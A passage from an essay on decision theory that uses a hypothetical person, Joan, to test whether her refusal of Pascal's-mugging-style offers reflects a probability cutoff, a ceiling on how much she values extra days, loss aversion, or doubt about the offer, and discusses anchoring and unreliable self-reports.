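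We then fix the prize at 10¹⁸ days and vary the odds. Joan pays at 1 in 1,000 and at 1 in 100,000, can't decide at 1 in a million, and refuses at 1 in 10 million. This suggests that 10¹⁸ days are worth about a million wallets to her. A 10⁻¹⁶ chance of them is then worth only

10⁻¹⁶ × 1,000,000 = 10⁻¹⁰ wallets,

or less than a hundred-thousandth of a second of happiness.

Joan's answers change little when the odds are restated as coin flips. She pays if she needs seventeen heads in a row (about 1 in 131,000), hesitates at twenty, and refuses at twenty-four (about 1 in 17 million). Describing the prize as 2.7 quadrillion years doesn't change her answers either.

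When we say that the 10¹⁸ days are already hers and will vanish tonight, she becomes slightly more willing to pay and accepts odds of 1 in 2 million. Loss aversion would have about this effect. In the original offer, only the wallet counts as a loss, but here the days do too. If losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains, she should accept odds about 2.25 times worse. But the odds of guessing sixteen digits are ten billion times worse than the odds at which she hesitates, so loss aversion can't explain why she refuses them. When we show her the two versions side by side, she decides they are the same choice and goes back to 1 in a million.

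Next we give her a free ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of 10,000 days. She happily swaps it for a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10 million days. We then offer a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10 billion days, and she says no because she can't think what she would do with 27 million years, though she would love to have 27,000. We also ask whether she would agree to play the sixteen-digit game every day for the rest of her life. She would give up all the happy days she has left, nearly 11,000, for about a 1 in 900 billion chance of winning. She refuses more firmly than before, even though the expected gain is more than a million days.

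Joan's first attempt at a rule is to ignore any chance below 1 in a million. We point out that she fastens her seat belt for a five-minute drive, when her risk of dying is perhaps 1 in 10 million. She doesn't want to stop doing that, so she drops the rule. Her second attempt is that no life, however long, could be worth more to her than about a million good days. One way to write this down is

value of N extra days = 1,000,000 × N / (N + 1,000,000) wallets.

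A few thousand days are then worth almost exactly one wallet each, while the value of a very long life approaches a million wallets. By this formula, her three tickets were worth about 99, 909 and 100 wallets, so it makes sense that she accepted the first swap and refused the second. Wearing a seat belt makes sense too. If the belt halves a 1 in 10 million risk of losing 11,000 days, it saves her about 48 seconds of life on average and takes two seconds to fasten.

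We haven't yet tested what the formula predicts at other prices. If the machine charged a tenth of a wallet, Joan should accept odds ten times worse, or about 1 in 10 million. If she were using a cutoff of 1 in a million, a lower price wouldn't change the worst odds she would take. When we ask her, she pays the lower price at 1 in 5 million and refuses at 1 in 20 million, which is consistent with the ceiling but not with the cutoff.

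Finally, we ask whether she is glad to be moved by this rule. Joan reads Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism and Barrett's reply, and says she would be annoyed with herself if she had paid. She doesn't envy people who would pay. She also rejects a silly rule we include, that one should pay more as the chance gets smaller. A month later, without her notes, she hesitates at about 1 in 700,000 instead of 1 in a million, and still refuses to play for sixteen digits.

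Joan's refusal expresses a value. In the alley, her disbelief was reason enough to keep her wallet, but she would also refuse an honest offer, and her reason for refusing it predicts her other choices. Her creed misdescribed her, because although she may still believe that the ten-billionth happy day would be as pleasant as the first, she won't risk her days in proportion to how many she might win.

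### Answers that would reverse the verdict

Suppose Joan refuses to give up one day for a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning 10¹⁸ days from the machine, and refuses again when the chance is 1 in 100, saying each time that it will never happen. The second offer is worth 10¹⁶ expected days. We then show her a bag with one red marble and 99 white ones, and she immediately bets her wallet on drawing the red one. If we describe the 10¹⁸ days as already hers and about to vanish, she gives up her day for a 1 in 10,000 chance of keeping them. She still refuses a single offer at 1 in 100, but agrees to a policy of accepting 500 of them once she works out that her chance of winning at least once is over 99 per cent.

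When we ask this Joan for her rule, she says every day counts the same and she wants to weigh each day by its probability. Only the answers she gave after we reworded the offers fit that rule. When she sees all her answers together, she says she had been treating small chances as no chance at all. She changes her mind about 1 in 100, then about 1 in 10,000, and after thinking for a while she plays for the sixteen digits, knowing she will almost certainly lose a happy day. A month later she would play again, and she wishes she had accepted the machine's first offer.

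In this case, a heuristic had overridden what she wanted. By the standards she holds after reflection, she was wrong to refuse the machine, though refusing the mugger was still sensible because she thinks the chance that he can deliver is only 10⁻²⁰.

If her final answers had been to accept at 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 but still refuse to play for sixteen digits, we would have found a shortcut without showing that it explained this refusal, because someone can round 1 in 100 down to zero by mistake and also have a ceiling on their utility. We would then have to find the new odds at which she hesitates and ask the remaining questions again.

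### When the answers mislead

The hardest part is getting Joan to believe the offer. Nobody can build a machine that awards 10¹⁸ days, so she has to imagine one, and she may doubt that it is honest even if she politely agrees that it is. If she maximised expected days, ordinary doubt wouldn't explain her refusal. If a ticket from an honest machine is worth 100 expected days, she should value it more than her wallet unless she thinks the machine is at least 99 per cent likely to cheat her.

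But if her doubts grow with the prize, they can produce exactly the same choices as a ceiling on how much she values extra days. Suppose she values days in proportion to their number and trusts the machine completely with prizes of up to a million days. Above that, her credence that it will honour its promise falls in proportion to the prize. A promise of N days is then worth N × (1,000,000 / N) = 1,000,000 days to her however large N is, so she would hesitate at odds of 1 in a million, just as she did. So it matters that she thought the machine 90 per cent likely to honour the largest prize. If she gave that figure only to be polite, we have mistaken her doubt about the machine for a limit on how much she values days.

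A better check would be to offer her a small side bet. She could choose between $10 if the machine pays its next 10¹⁸-day winner and $10 if she draws a red marble from a bag of 100. If she prefers the machine even if 80 of the marbles are red, she believes in it about as much as she said. She still has to imagine the machine, but her answer no longer depends on how much she wants the days.

The order of the questions can also affect the answers. Slovic and colleagues describe *anchoring*, in which people start from some figure and adjust too little. If we start at odds of 1 in 10¹⁶ and improve them, Joan may refuse until they reach 1 in 10,000. If we start at an even chance and worsen the odds, she may keep paying until they reach 1 in 10 million. Asking in both directions, some weeks apart, would show how large the effect is. A thousandfold difference would leave us unsure of the longest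 odds she would accept, but both figures are so far from 1 in 10¹⁶ that she would still refuse at those odds.

We should also be wary of her explanations. Slovic and colleagues report that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson concluded from six experiments that people are unaware of what affects their judgements. Joan may have kept her wallet because she disliked the mugger's shoes, and made up the ceiling afterwards. The seat belt and the lower price are therefore better evidence of her motives than anything she says about them, because a reason she made up for one refusal probably wouldn't predict how she acts in situations that look so different.

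Some people may have no settled preference to find. The students in Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other, may have had no fixed ranking of the two. If Joan hesitated at 1 in 50 on Monday and 1 in a billion on Tuesday, and neither answer seemed wrong to her afterwards, we should conclude that she has no settled preference about offers with odds between those two. She might still have a settled preference about offers with odds of 10⁻¹⁶ if she refused them on both days.

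Joan may also have settled on a ceiling only because we kept asking. She can still endorse it, but it wouldn't explain her refusal in the alley, where she may have kept her wallet simply because she was suspicious.
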